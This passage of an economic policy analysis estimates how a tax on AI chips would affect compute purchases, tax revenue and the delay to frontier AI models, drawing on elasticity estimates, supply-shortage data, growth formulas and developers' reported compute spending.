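One claim is that cheaper AI leads people to use so much more of it that total spending rises. This is Jevons' paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed something similar with coal. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, point out that this requires an elasticity above 1. They quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wrote that "lower prices lead to much more use". But spending can fall even when use grows a lot. If the price falls by 90 per cent and use grows fivefold, the elasticity is only 0.7 and spending halves.

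The other claim is that the leading companies will buy chips whatever they cost. 劉 (2026) writes in *拆解科技巨頭最新財報* that big technology companies see investing too little as more dangerous than investing too much. Roytburg (2026) writes in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the whole boom rests on the premise that demand for compute is "close to infinite".

If the first claim is right, demand is elastic and a chip tax could cut purchases sharply, provided supply is elastic too. If the second is right, *D* is close to zero and the tax mostly raises money. Someone who believes both has to explain why buyers who would use far more AI if it were cheaper wouldn't use less if it cost more.

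There are ways to reconcile them. An office manager deciding how many queries the staff may run is a different buyer from a rich developer racing to finish a model. A company may also be unable to change its plans this year and quite able to change them in three. Narayanan and Pace offer a third explanation, which is that elasticity depends on how well AI substitutes for human work. In their model

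*D* = *f* − (*f* − 1) × *r*

where *f* measures how easily customers can swap AI for people and *r* is AI's share of what they spend on the two together. Suppose AI has a quarter of the spending. If AI mostly assists people, with *f* at 0.5, then *D* is about 0.6. If it can replace them fairly easily, with *f* at 2, *D* is 1.75. The model contains no estimate of *f* from data, but it gives a reason to expect AI demand to become more sensitive to price as the systems improve.

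Recent spending figures don't settle which claim is right. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023 and that spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. It quotes the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who sees this as an example of Jevons' paradox. But the two figures cover different periods, so they can't be used together to calculate an elasticity.

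*Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026), an analysis for the trading firm Citadel Securities, uses price and spending data that are closer together in time. Token prices fell by 40 per cent between the end of June and mid-August, while AI spending per employee rose by 49 per cent in July among the top 1 per cent of firms. If both changes had happened over the same weeks and nothing else had changed, usage would have grown about 2.5 times and the elasticity would be 1.8. Flight tentatively concludes that demand is elastic, but admits that good data on both prices and quantities are scarce.

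In August, by contrast, Roytburg reports that the top 1 per cent of spenders on Ramp, the corporate spending platform whose data Flight had used, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent, even though the price businesses paid per million tokens had fallen 41 per cent from its March peak. Estimates that go from far above 1 in July to below 1 in August probably don't measure elasticity. Part of the fall in price also came from businesses switching to cheaper models, which lowers the average price even if no seller cuts a price. The share of usage going to frontier models dropped from 53 to 45 per cent in about a month.

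### Why purchases kept growing as prices rose

The 2026 rise in the price of compute itself looks like a better test. GPU rents normally fall as a chip ages, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from April, reports a 40 per cent rise in rents on one-year contracts for Nvidia's H100, an older chip. By August an H100 cost nearly $3 an hour to rent, up from just under $2 in January, and the newer B200 had gone from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80, according to 世界新聞網's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). From 1 October the cloud company Nebius raised its list price for a B200 from $7.15 to $8.50 an hour, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports.

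These figures are rough, though it is clear enough that rents rose over the year as a whole. In late October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published rent increases since January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives them as 160 per cent for the H200, 120 per cent for the B200 and 35 per cent for the H100, while iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143, 111 and 54 per cent from the same source. Rents also did not rise steadily. iXBT reports that rents for the H100 and B200 dipped to about 23 per cent below their January level in the first quarter, and Flight cites a market measure in which H100 prices fell 41 per cent from a peak in May before partly recovering. S&P Global Energy, which now publishes daily GPU rental prices, says they vary by chip generation, provider, type of service and contract, which makes comparable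 capacity hard to price.

Companies kept buying chips. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $51.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) and more than doubled over the next year. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet spent $207 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, mostly on chips and data centres, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that their 2026 total could reach $740 billion. Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026) puts their 2025 total at $410 billion.

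These buyers wanted far more compute in October than in January, for reasons unrelated to its price. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled in a single quarter, from $9 billion to over $25 billion, and that AI companies that had just raised capital were also looking for GPUs. When demand grows like this, price and quantity can rise together however sensitive buyers are to price, so a rise in both doesn't show that buyers ignore price.

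Suppose the price of compute rises by 50 per cent in a year and purchases double. To work out *D*, we need to know how many chips buyers would have wanted at the old price. If they would have wanted 2.4 times as many as the year before, *D* is 0.5. If they would have wanted 3 times as many, *D* is 1, and if 4.5 times as many, *D* is 2. If a chip tax had caused the price rise, it would have cut purchases below what they would otherwise have been in all three cases, even though sales still doubled.

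Spending figures also combine price and quantity. In April, Meta raised its budget for the year to as much as $145 billion, partly because components had become more expensive, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). This is about the closest thing to direct evidence of how a frontier developer responds to a price rise, and it fits a short-run elasticity below 1. The evidence would be stronger if Meta had said how many chips it planned to buy before and after the price rise.

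Economists usually measure how purchases respond to price by finding a price change that demand didn't cause, such as one that follows a factory fire. The memory shortage of 2026 doesn't qualify, because surging demand for AI caused it. A chip tax would be a good experiment, but it would provide evidence only after a government had passed it.

### Evidence that supply is tight

Buyers could not get all the compute they wanted in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive said in November 2025 that cloud GPUs were sold out. By June 2026, Apollo (2026) was describing rentable GPUs as effectively sold out, with shortages at many layers of the supply chain. Mint lists shortages of memory chips, fibre-optic cable, electric power, water for cooling chip factories and land for data centres. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies told Mint that the big cloud companies were "having to wait, or spend more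 to get in".

Frontier developers also ran short of compute. Anthropic suffered frequent outages and OpenAI announced the end of its video product Sora, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Tunguz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief on "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute". CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, raised its prices by 20 per cent and its minimum contract from one year to three.

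Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tried to measure the shortage by estimating how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips could produce if they all served Kimi K2.6, a large open model. It put capacity at the end of 2025 at between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second. The low end is for long requests, which each need far more memory and calculation. It put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion, partly by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. There was therefore enough capacity for short requests, but possibly already too little for the long ones that coding agents make. The trend was more worrying, because demand was growing about 10-fold a year and capacity about 3.4-fold.

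If those growth rates are right, the price of compute would roughly triple in a year if *D* were 1 and rise by about 70 per cent if *D* were 2. H200 rents have risen at roughly the first rate and H100 rents more slowly than the second, so the comparison doesn't settle the elasticity. Epoch AI says its estimates are very uncertain. The tenfold figure comes from counts of tokens processed, which grew partly because tokens got cheaper and small models got better.

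A shortage weakens a chip tax in two ways. First, *S* is low, so sellers absorb most of the tax. Second, sellers may have kept prices so low that buyers want more chips than are available, and a tax can then remove this excess demand without reducing sales. Suppose 100 chips are available at $100 each and buyers would take 120 at that price. If *D* is 1, a 20 per cent tax raises the buyers' price to $120, at which they want exactly 100. The seller still sells 100 chips and receives $100 for each.

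Nvidia's contracts commit it to high output for a while. By late October it had promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, and it expects to take $203 billion of that in the financial year ending in January 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that has to pay for memory and factory capacity anyway would rather sell chips at a lower margin than leave the parts unused. So for the first year or so of a tax, an *S* of 0.25 or less seems reasonable. A 100 per cent tax would then reduce purchases by perhaps 10 to 15 per cent at most, and a 25 per cent tax by about 4 per cent.

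### A tax can raise a fortune and slow little

Chip supply is so tight that a chip tax could easily raise a lot of money but slow AI development very little, which is the outcome Gordon and Patel warn of.

With the 100 per cent tax and *D* at 1, buyers spend the same total on chips as before, tax included, and half of it goes to the treasury. On Nvidia's data-centre sales of about $430 billion a year, that is about $215 billion. The treasury gets this sum whether supply is perfectly elastic and purchases halve, or supply is fixed and purchases don't change, so tax receipts alone can't show whether purchases have fallen. If supply is fixed, the whole sum comes out of the profits of Nvidia and its suppliers. Some people would welcome that, but the tax wouldn't slow AI development.

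A tax can sometimes raise a lot of money and also cut purchases heavily, as in the case with elastic supply. The two goals conflict sharply when demand is elastic as well. With *D* at 2 and sellers' prices unchanged, receipts peak at a tax rate of 100 per cent, when the government collects a quarter of what buyers used to spend. At 300 per cent, purchases are 94 per cent lower than without the tax, but the government collects only 19 per cent of that earlier spending. A government that wanted to slow AI might choose the higher rate, while one that had already promised the money to a jobs programme would be reluctant to go past the peak.

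### When the tax would start to bind

Chip supply becomes more elastic with time, because companies can build factories. Nvidia is already expanding packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working chip, through agreements worth nearly $3 billion with the manufacturer Amkor and billions more invested at another, SPIL. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) adds that the capacity reserved for Nvidia at Kinsus, which makes the boards that chips sit on, will grow to more than 3.5 times its present size. A tax cuts purchases more when supply is more elastic. With *D* at 1, a 100 per cent tax cuts them by 13 per cent when *S* is 0.25, 29 per cent when *S* is 1 and 43 per cent when *S* is 4.

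Forecasts differ on how soon the shortage will ease. Bank of America expects demand to exceed supply until at least 2029, according to The Decoder. Long-term rental prices imply that the shortage will ease a little before then. In mid-July, immediate rental of an H100 cost about 13 per cent more than a 36-month commitment, Flight reports, though part of that gap is because chips lose value as they age.

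More competition among chip makers would also shrink the profit margins that could absorb a tax. Google has started selling its TPUs directly to a few outside customers, and Amazon makes its own accelerators. But if power becomes the main bottleneck, a chip tax could stay ineffective for longer, since a company that can get electricity for only 100,000 chips may well buy that many with or without the tax.

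Chip buyers may run short of money. The four largest spenders invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, almost exactly the $498 billion their operations brought in, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, their operations brought in $144 billion more than they invested. Bank of America thinks the big cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and run about $163 billion short of cash, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports. A company that has borrowed all it can has a fixed budget, so if the price it pays for chips doubles, it buys half as many (an elasticity of 1), however much it needs them.

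The fall in purchases also depends on how long people expect the tax to last. Chip makers who believe it is permanent will expect lower profits and build fewer factories, so purchases in 2029 or 2030 could be well below what they would have been without the tax, even if first-year sales hardly changed. If chip makers think the next Congress will repeal the tax, they have much less reason to change their plans.

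## How long fewer chips delay frontier models

A 100 per cent chip tax might cut purchases by 10 to 15 per cent in its first year. If buyers' price elasticity is 1 and factories can eventually adjust their output freely, the cut could grow to 50 per cent. The resulting delay depends on how fast compute is growing. A developer that loses half its compute has to wait for the remainder to double, which takes about half a year at recent growth rates.

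### From fewer chips to months of delay

Let *G* be the factor by which a developer's compute multiplies each year. Let *R* be the factor by which a tax reduces it, so *R* is 2 if compute halves and 1.15 if it falls by 13 per cent. Without the tax, compute after *T* years is *G*^*T* times today's level. With the tax, it is *G*^*T* ÷ *R*. To reach the same level, the taxed developer needs enough extra time for growth to make up the factor *R*, so

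delay in years = ln(*R*) ÷ ln(*G*)

Several growth rates could serve as *G*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) gives fivefold yearly growth for the compute used to train frontier language models, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's installed stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

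| What grows | Yearly growth | Delay if it falls 13% | Delay if it halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in frontier training runs | 5-fold | 1.0 months | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4-fold | 1.2 months | 6.0 months |
| World stock of AI chips | 3-fold | 1.5 months | 7.6 months |
| New chips sold | 2.5-fold | 1.8 months | 9.1 months |
| New chips sold, if spending stopped growing | 1.49-fold | 4.2 months | 21 months |

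The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar spent on chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year. It shows that the same tax causes a much longer delay when compute grows slowly.

For now, the first two rows describe a frontier developer best. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the chip industry because they are taking a larger share of its output, but they can't do that for long. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They hold 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the industry does.

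The table also assumes that the developer loses the compute all at once, whereas a tax on sales affects only new chips. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, 60 per cent of the chips in use at the end of a year arrived during it. A tax that halves purchases leaves the stock 30 per cent smaller after one year than it would otherwise have been, and 42 per cent smaller after two. The delay is 4.7 months after the first year and 7.1 months after the second, and it approaches nine months in later years.

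### Why a constant tax only shifts the curve

Steady growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. A tax at a constant rate moves the line down without making it less steep. If *k* is the combined elasticity from earlier, *D* × *S* ÷ (*D* + *S*), and *t* is the tax rate, then

delay in years = *k* × ln(1 + *t*) ÷ ln(*G*)

No term on the right-hand side grows with time, so the delay doesn't grow either. Once the stock has adjusted, a developer that is five months behind in the third year is still five months behind in the tenth.

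The delay does grow for a while as supply becomes more elastic. With *D* at 1 and fivefold growth, a 100 per cent tax costs a developer about 1 month when *S* is 0.25, 2.6 months when *S* is 1 and 4.1 months when *S* is 4. A much higher rate adds less than one might expect, because the formula takes its logarithm. At a combined elasticity of 1, a 10,300 per cent tax would remove 99 per cent of purchases and still delay development by less than three years. (Nobody knows what the elasticity would be at such prices, and some developers would simply go out of business.)

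In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues for a mix of taxes and caps, and says that a tax slows progress less over time. As AI improves, companies are willing to pay more for compute, so they buy more of it despite the tax. A cap fixed at one level would stop them from buying more.

### How fast the tax would have to rise

The tax has to keep rising to make the line less steep. Suppose a government wants to slow compute growth from fivefold to 2.24-fold a year, which halves the slope because 2.24 is the square root of 5. Purchases then have to fall by a further factor of 2.24 every year, relative to what they would have been without the tax. With a combined elasticity of 1, 1 + *t* has to grow by the same factor every year. If sellers keep their own prices unchanged, the buyer's price also has to rise 2.24-fold a year relative to what it would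 have been without the tax.

| Combined elasticity | Tax after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400% | 2,400% | 12,400% |
| 1 | 124% | 400% | 1,018% |
| 2 | 50% | 124% | 234% |

A capability that would have taken three years to reach would now take six. With a combined elasticity of 1, the tax would be 12,400 per cent by then. If supply is as tight as it was in 2026 and the combined elasticity is 0.2, the tax would have to exceed 5,000 per cent in the first year.

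Buyers' costs would rise somewhat more slowly than that, because improvements in chips make a given amount of computing about a third cheaper each year. With those improvements included, the tax in the middle row makes computing about 50 per cent more expensive each year.

A legislature would be more likely to raise the tax in equal steps, say to 100, then 200, then 300 per cent. Each step would slow growth less than the one before, because it would raise the price by a smaller proportion. With a combined elasticity of 1, fivefold growth would fall to 2.5-fold in the first year, then rise to 3.3-fold in the second and 3.75-fold in the third.

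Developers could also buy early. If they know that waiting a year makes the same computing 50 per cent more expensive, they will order as many chips as they can before the next increase. Tight supply limits this, but the scheduled increases could still raise orders in the first year, when the tax is supposed to start slowing developers down.

### Better algorithms can shorten the delay

So far, the delay is the time it takes to reach a given amount of compute. Developers also find ways to get the same capability from less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. *Effective compute* is compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If algorithms improve by a factor of *H* every year however many chips a developer has, then

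delay in years = ln(*R*) ÷ [ln(*G*) + ln(*H*)]

If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, halving compute delays frontier models by 3.1 months, compared with 5.2 months if algorithms don't improve. With the same growth in compute and efficiency, a 13 per cent cut delays them by less than three weeks.

Estimates of *H* differ a lot. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. One estimate is for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model on text, where progress is threefold a year. Two estimates for the whole process of building a model are 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. At tenfold, halving compute would cause a delay of only about two months.

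Ordinary algorithmic progress would happen without the tax too, so it doesn't cancel the delay. A developer needs extra progress to stay on schedule. If it loses half its compute over a year, its algorithms have to improve sixfold that year instead of threefold, which seems hard to achieve. If it loses 13 per cent, they have to improve by a factor of 3.45, which a company with a new reason to save chips might well manage.

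Research on better algorithms also uses chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A company that loses 13 per cent of its R&D compute could keep its next training run at full size by cutting experiments by about 14 per cent. The next model would then arrive on time, but the cut would affect later models because the company would make some discoveries late or not at all.

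Small experiments may not be a good substitute for large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which pretraining methods have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. felipecalerof gives the example of reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. This would not have worked meaningfully on a model as small as GPT-2, however much research compute its developers had. Fewer chips could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as training.

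### A model in which research needs compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model has a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour if it completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

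Let *Y* be the time horizon, *C* the compute used for training, *E* the compute used for experiments and *A* the efficiency of algorithms. The model has two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

In the first, *F* is some function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second describes research. If λ is larger, experiments yield more. If β is larger, ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the percentage growth of *A* falls as *A* rises unless *E* rises too. The two effects balance when

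growth of *A* = (λ ÷ β) × growth of *E*

Let γ be the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1 per cent more effective compute. Then

growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments take constant shares of R&D compute, so *C* and *E* grow at the same rate. Combining the equations gives

growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

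These are all continuous growth rates, or slopes on a logarithmic chart. The time horizon and R&D compute have both grown at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If it stays that way, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The model supports the simpler delay formula. A constant tax lowers *C* and *E* by the same factor, and algorithms eventually fall behind by the same number of months as compute. When compute grows fivefold a year, halving it therefore delays frontier models by the full 5.2 months, not 3.1. A rising tax that halves compute growth would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 14.

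Whitfill and colleagues also try a version in which human researchers contribute. If the number of researchers keeps growing as before, halving compute growth then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The change is small, considering that this version gives researchers about two-thirds of the weight in research.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. The line should also have the same slope for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each comes in several sizes that its developer trained in much the same way.

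They had 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. They measured Llama's time horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the other time horizons from benchmark scores. After allowing for differences in level between combinations of model family and benchmark, a single slope shared by all the combinations explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation.

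The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. This may be because Meta trained every Llama model on the same amount of text, so the largest got less than was best for its size. After correcting for this, a single slope explained 95 per cent of the variation.

The result fits the model, but Whitfill and colleagues don't regard it as decisive. It comes from only two families, and many other models of AI progress would also predict a straight line. The test also holds algorithms constant, so it provides no evidence about the research equation.

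### Forecasts of a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues then asked what would happen if compute grew more slowly for financial reasons. They used OpenAI's spending forecasts, which appeared in *The Information* in September 2025, and assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate. In this scenario, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

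AI that can complete one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80 per cent because more of the progress towards that later milestone happens after compute growth has slowed. If γ falls as models get larger, as the flattening line suggests it might, the delays grow. AI that can complete one-week tasks half the time then arrives seven years late instead of two.

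These are forecasts for a lasting change in slope. A rising tax could have an effect like this, but a constant one could not.

OpenAI has since raised its spending plans. In February 2026 it told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reports that the projection later rose to around $750 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that a July presentation put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that part of the increase from $600 billion to $856 billion may come from counting infrastructure in only one of the two figures.

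Even the largest of these plans implies that OpenAI's compute will grow more slowly than in the past. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Spending would then have to grow by about 65 per cent a year to total $856 billion, or 45 per cent a year to total $600 billion. If chips also improve by 49 per cent a year, OpenAI's compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year under the larger plan and 2.2-fold under the smaller one, compared with fourfold in 2024 and 2025. By the proportional rule, the time horizon would grow at 65 per cent of its recent pace under the larger plan and 56 per cent under the smaller one. The slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues forecast is therefore probably too severe, but there is still reason to expect one despite the higher spending.

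Slower growth would also make a chip tax more effective. At 2.5-fold growth, halving OpenAI's compute costs it nine months instead of six.

### If AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the number of researchers, human or AI, doesn't limit algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. They say their model holds only until such a process begins, if one ever does.

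Cunningham and colleagues work out when improvement of this kind would sustain itself. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. They multiply three numbers:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms)

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even when compute and human labour stay constant. They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency both seem to triple each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and set the third number at 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, each additional ECI point must then raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 per cent since coding agents appeared,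 which gives a product of about 0.6.

The 15 per cent threshold is sensitive to assumptions about how fast algorithms improve and research effort grows. If algorithms improve tenfold a year while research effort triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which is below the current estimate. But research effort may now be more than tripling each year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

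Other evidence from 2026 shows that AI is becoming more useful to researchers, but doesn't show how close it is to replacing them. Cunningham and colleagues list self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers and roughly 4 times in Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. In tests run by their developers, models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but still failed most complex debugging tasks.

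Some evidence goes against strict proportionality between compute growth and progress. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It reports no matching increase in the growth of training compute, and growth in new chip capacity has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold. Reasoning therefore seems to have sped up progress without an equal increase in compute growth. But there is little data on the compute used for leading closed models since early 2025, and developers needed a lot of compute to make reasoning work.

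The length of the delay depends largely on whether good ideas can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this in two ways and gets opposite answers. In the baseline model, compute and research labour are strong substitutes, so a company with fewer chips can compensate with more research labour. In the alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

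A chip tax applies to the accelerators that run automated AI researchers, but not to human scientists' salaries. As AI takes over more of the research, a larger share of the research cost becomes taxable. Even so, the tax wouldn't reliably slow AI development, because better software lets each chip do more research.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months, and total compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, but by the end of the period, research goes ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute. On these assumptions, a tax that halved compute from the first day would lengthen the period to about 22 months. Gan takes the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project,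 a forecasting group, so the four-month delay illustrates the mechanism and isn't a forecast.

### What happens when the tax ends

The delay may not last once the government removes the tax, because developers can then use the better algorithms and chip designs that accumulated while it was in force. felipecalerof calls the result a "snapback", a period in which capabilities rise faster than they would have without the slowdown.

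Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* traces the AI boom to a similar buildup of potential before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to chips for language models. Vast amounts of text were available for training. Once demand appeared, AI companies could expand very quickly.

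A chip tax creates less of an overhang than a ban on large training runs, because companies don't accumulate unused chips. But they could still catch up quickly after the tax is repealed. Under the tax that halves purchases, if the untaxed stock grows 2.5-fold a year, developers are 7.1 months behind when the government repeals the tax after two years. If purchases immediately return to where they would have been without the tax, the stock grows 3.6-fold in the following year. The delay shrinks to 2.4 months one year after repeal and to less than a month after two. This would require factories to supply all those chips immediately, which is unlikely after two years of weak sales.

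This matters because extra time helps safety work more in some periods than others. felipecalerof argues that safety work is most valuable in a "critical window", when systems are close to a dangerous capability but don't yet have it. Researchers can then study realistic examples and use strong AI to help them. If the tax ends just before this window, the snapback moves developers through it faster than if there had been no tax. The tax has to last through the window to give researchers more time in it. A slowly rising cap could also give them more time.

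Gan's model shows how much growing compute can add to an overhang. In one calculation, the leading country stops developing stronger AI and a rival six months behind tries to catch up. The rival needs 12 months if it starts at once. If it waits two years while its compute grows, it then needs only 5.7 months. A chip tax would reduce this effect if it slowed compute growth, but under a constant tax, compute eventually grows as fast as before.

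A long tax may leave less of an overhang for each year it lasts than a short one. As felipecalerof points out, chip makers would learn less during several years of weak demand. They would also have fewer factories, so when the tax ended, developers would want many more chips than the industry could make.

A government could also lower the tax gradually to avoid a sudden jump in purchases. But buyers who expect a cut have a reason to wait for it, so purchases would fall just before each cut and surge just after. Many small cuts would therefore be safer than a few large ones.

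## Whether the tax falls on training or on everyday use

Halving a developer's compute delays its next model by five or six months only if the cut comes out of the compute used for R&D. A tax on chip sales is the same whether the buyer uses the chip to train a frontier model or to predict the shape of a protein, so the buyer decides which use to give up.

### How developers divide their compute

The best current figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The article estimates that free access to Anthropic's model Claude took at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training,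 research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

Earlier figures rely on press reports. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and, according to Epoch AI, $1.8 billion on inference. For 2025, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute at a roughly even split between the two, though another of its analyses assumes that inference took 40 per cent around the time of GPT-5.

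| Developer and period | R&D and internal use | Inference for customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 74% | about 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 50–60% | 40–50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | about 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34% |

OpenAI's capacity figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Total inference on those models would therefore be larger than those figures imply.

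Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and their share is small at other developers too. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate it at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, over periods that run into 2025 (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Some of the rest goes on models that are never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably make up a smaller share of computation than of spending.

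Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together used probably less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If 60 per cent of their compute goes to R&D, frontier R&D uses less than 30 per cent of the world total, and final training runs use perhaps 3 to 6 per cent at most. A flat chip tax would therefore raise most of its revenue from uses other than frontier R&D.

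### Which use shrinks first

A developer that has to economise gives up the chip-hours worth least to it. If it has divided its chips sensibly, the last hour in each use is worth about the same. When the price goes up, the use with the most hours worth only slightly more than that shrinks fastest.

Suppose a developer uses 60 chips for R&D and 40 for inference, and a tax doubles the price it pays for chips. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.25 for R&D and 1 for inference, the developer keeps about 50 chips for R&D and 20 for inference. Its total compute falls by 30 per cent. If R&D compute fell by the same percentage, the delay would be 2.6 months, assuming compute grows fivefold a year. But R&D compute falls by only 16 per cent, so the delay is 1.3 months.

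Those elasticities are invented, but Anthropic's choices suggest that it values R&D very highly. In the first half of 2026 it earned nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on compute for paying customers. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes its prospectus as saying that "customer demand exceeds available compute". Yet Anthropic spent two and a half times as much on compute for R&D as on compute for paying customers.

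Anthropic could have moved chips from R&D to serving customers, since it manages its capacity as a single pool and assigns it where it is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Its managers presumably thought that the last dollar of R&D compute was worth at least as much as the business they were turning away, which may have been worth much less than the average of $7. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and says the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. A company that believes this would protect its R&D compute for as long as it could.

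But Anthropic would probably protect its paid inference too. Even if a tax had doubled the cost of serving customers, Anthropic would have kept 71 cents of each dollar of revenue after that cost, compared with 85 cents without the tax. Free users look more exposed, as do companies that host open models and compete on price, and university laboratories with fixed grants. OpenAI's response to the 2026 shortage fits this pattern, since it closed its customer video product, Sora, and carried on developing models.

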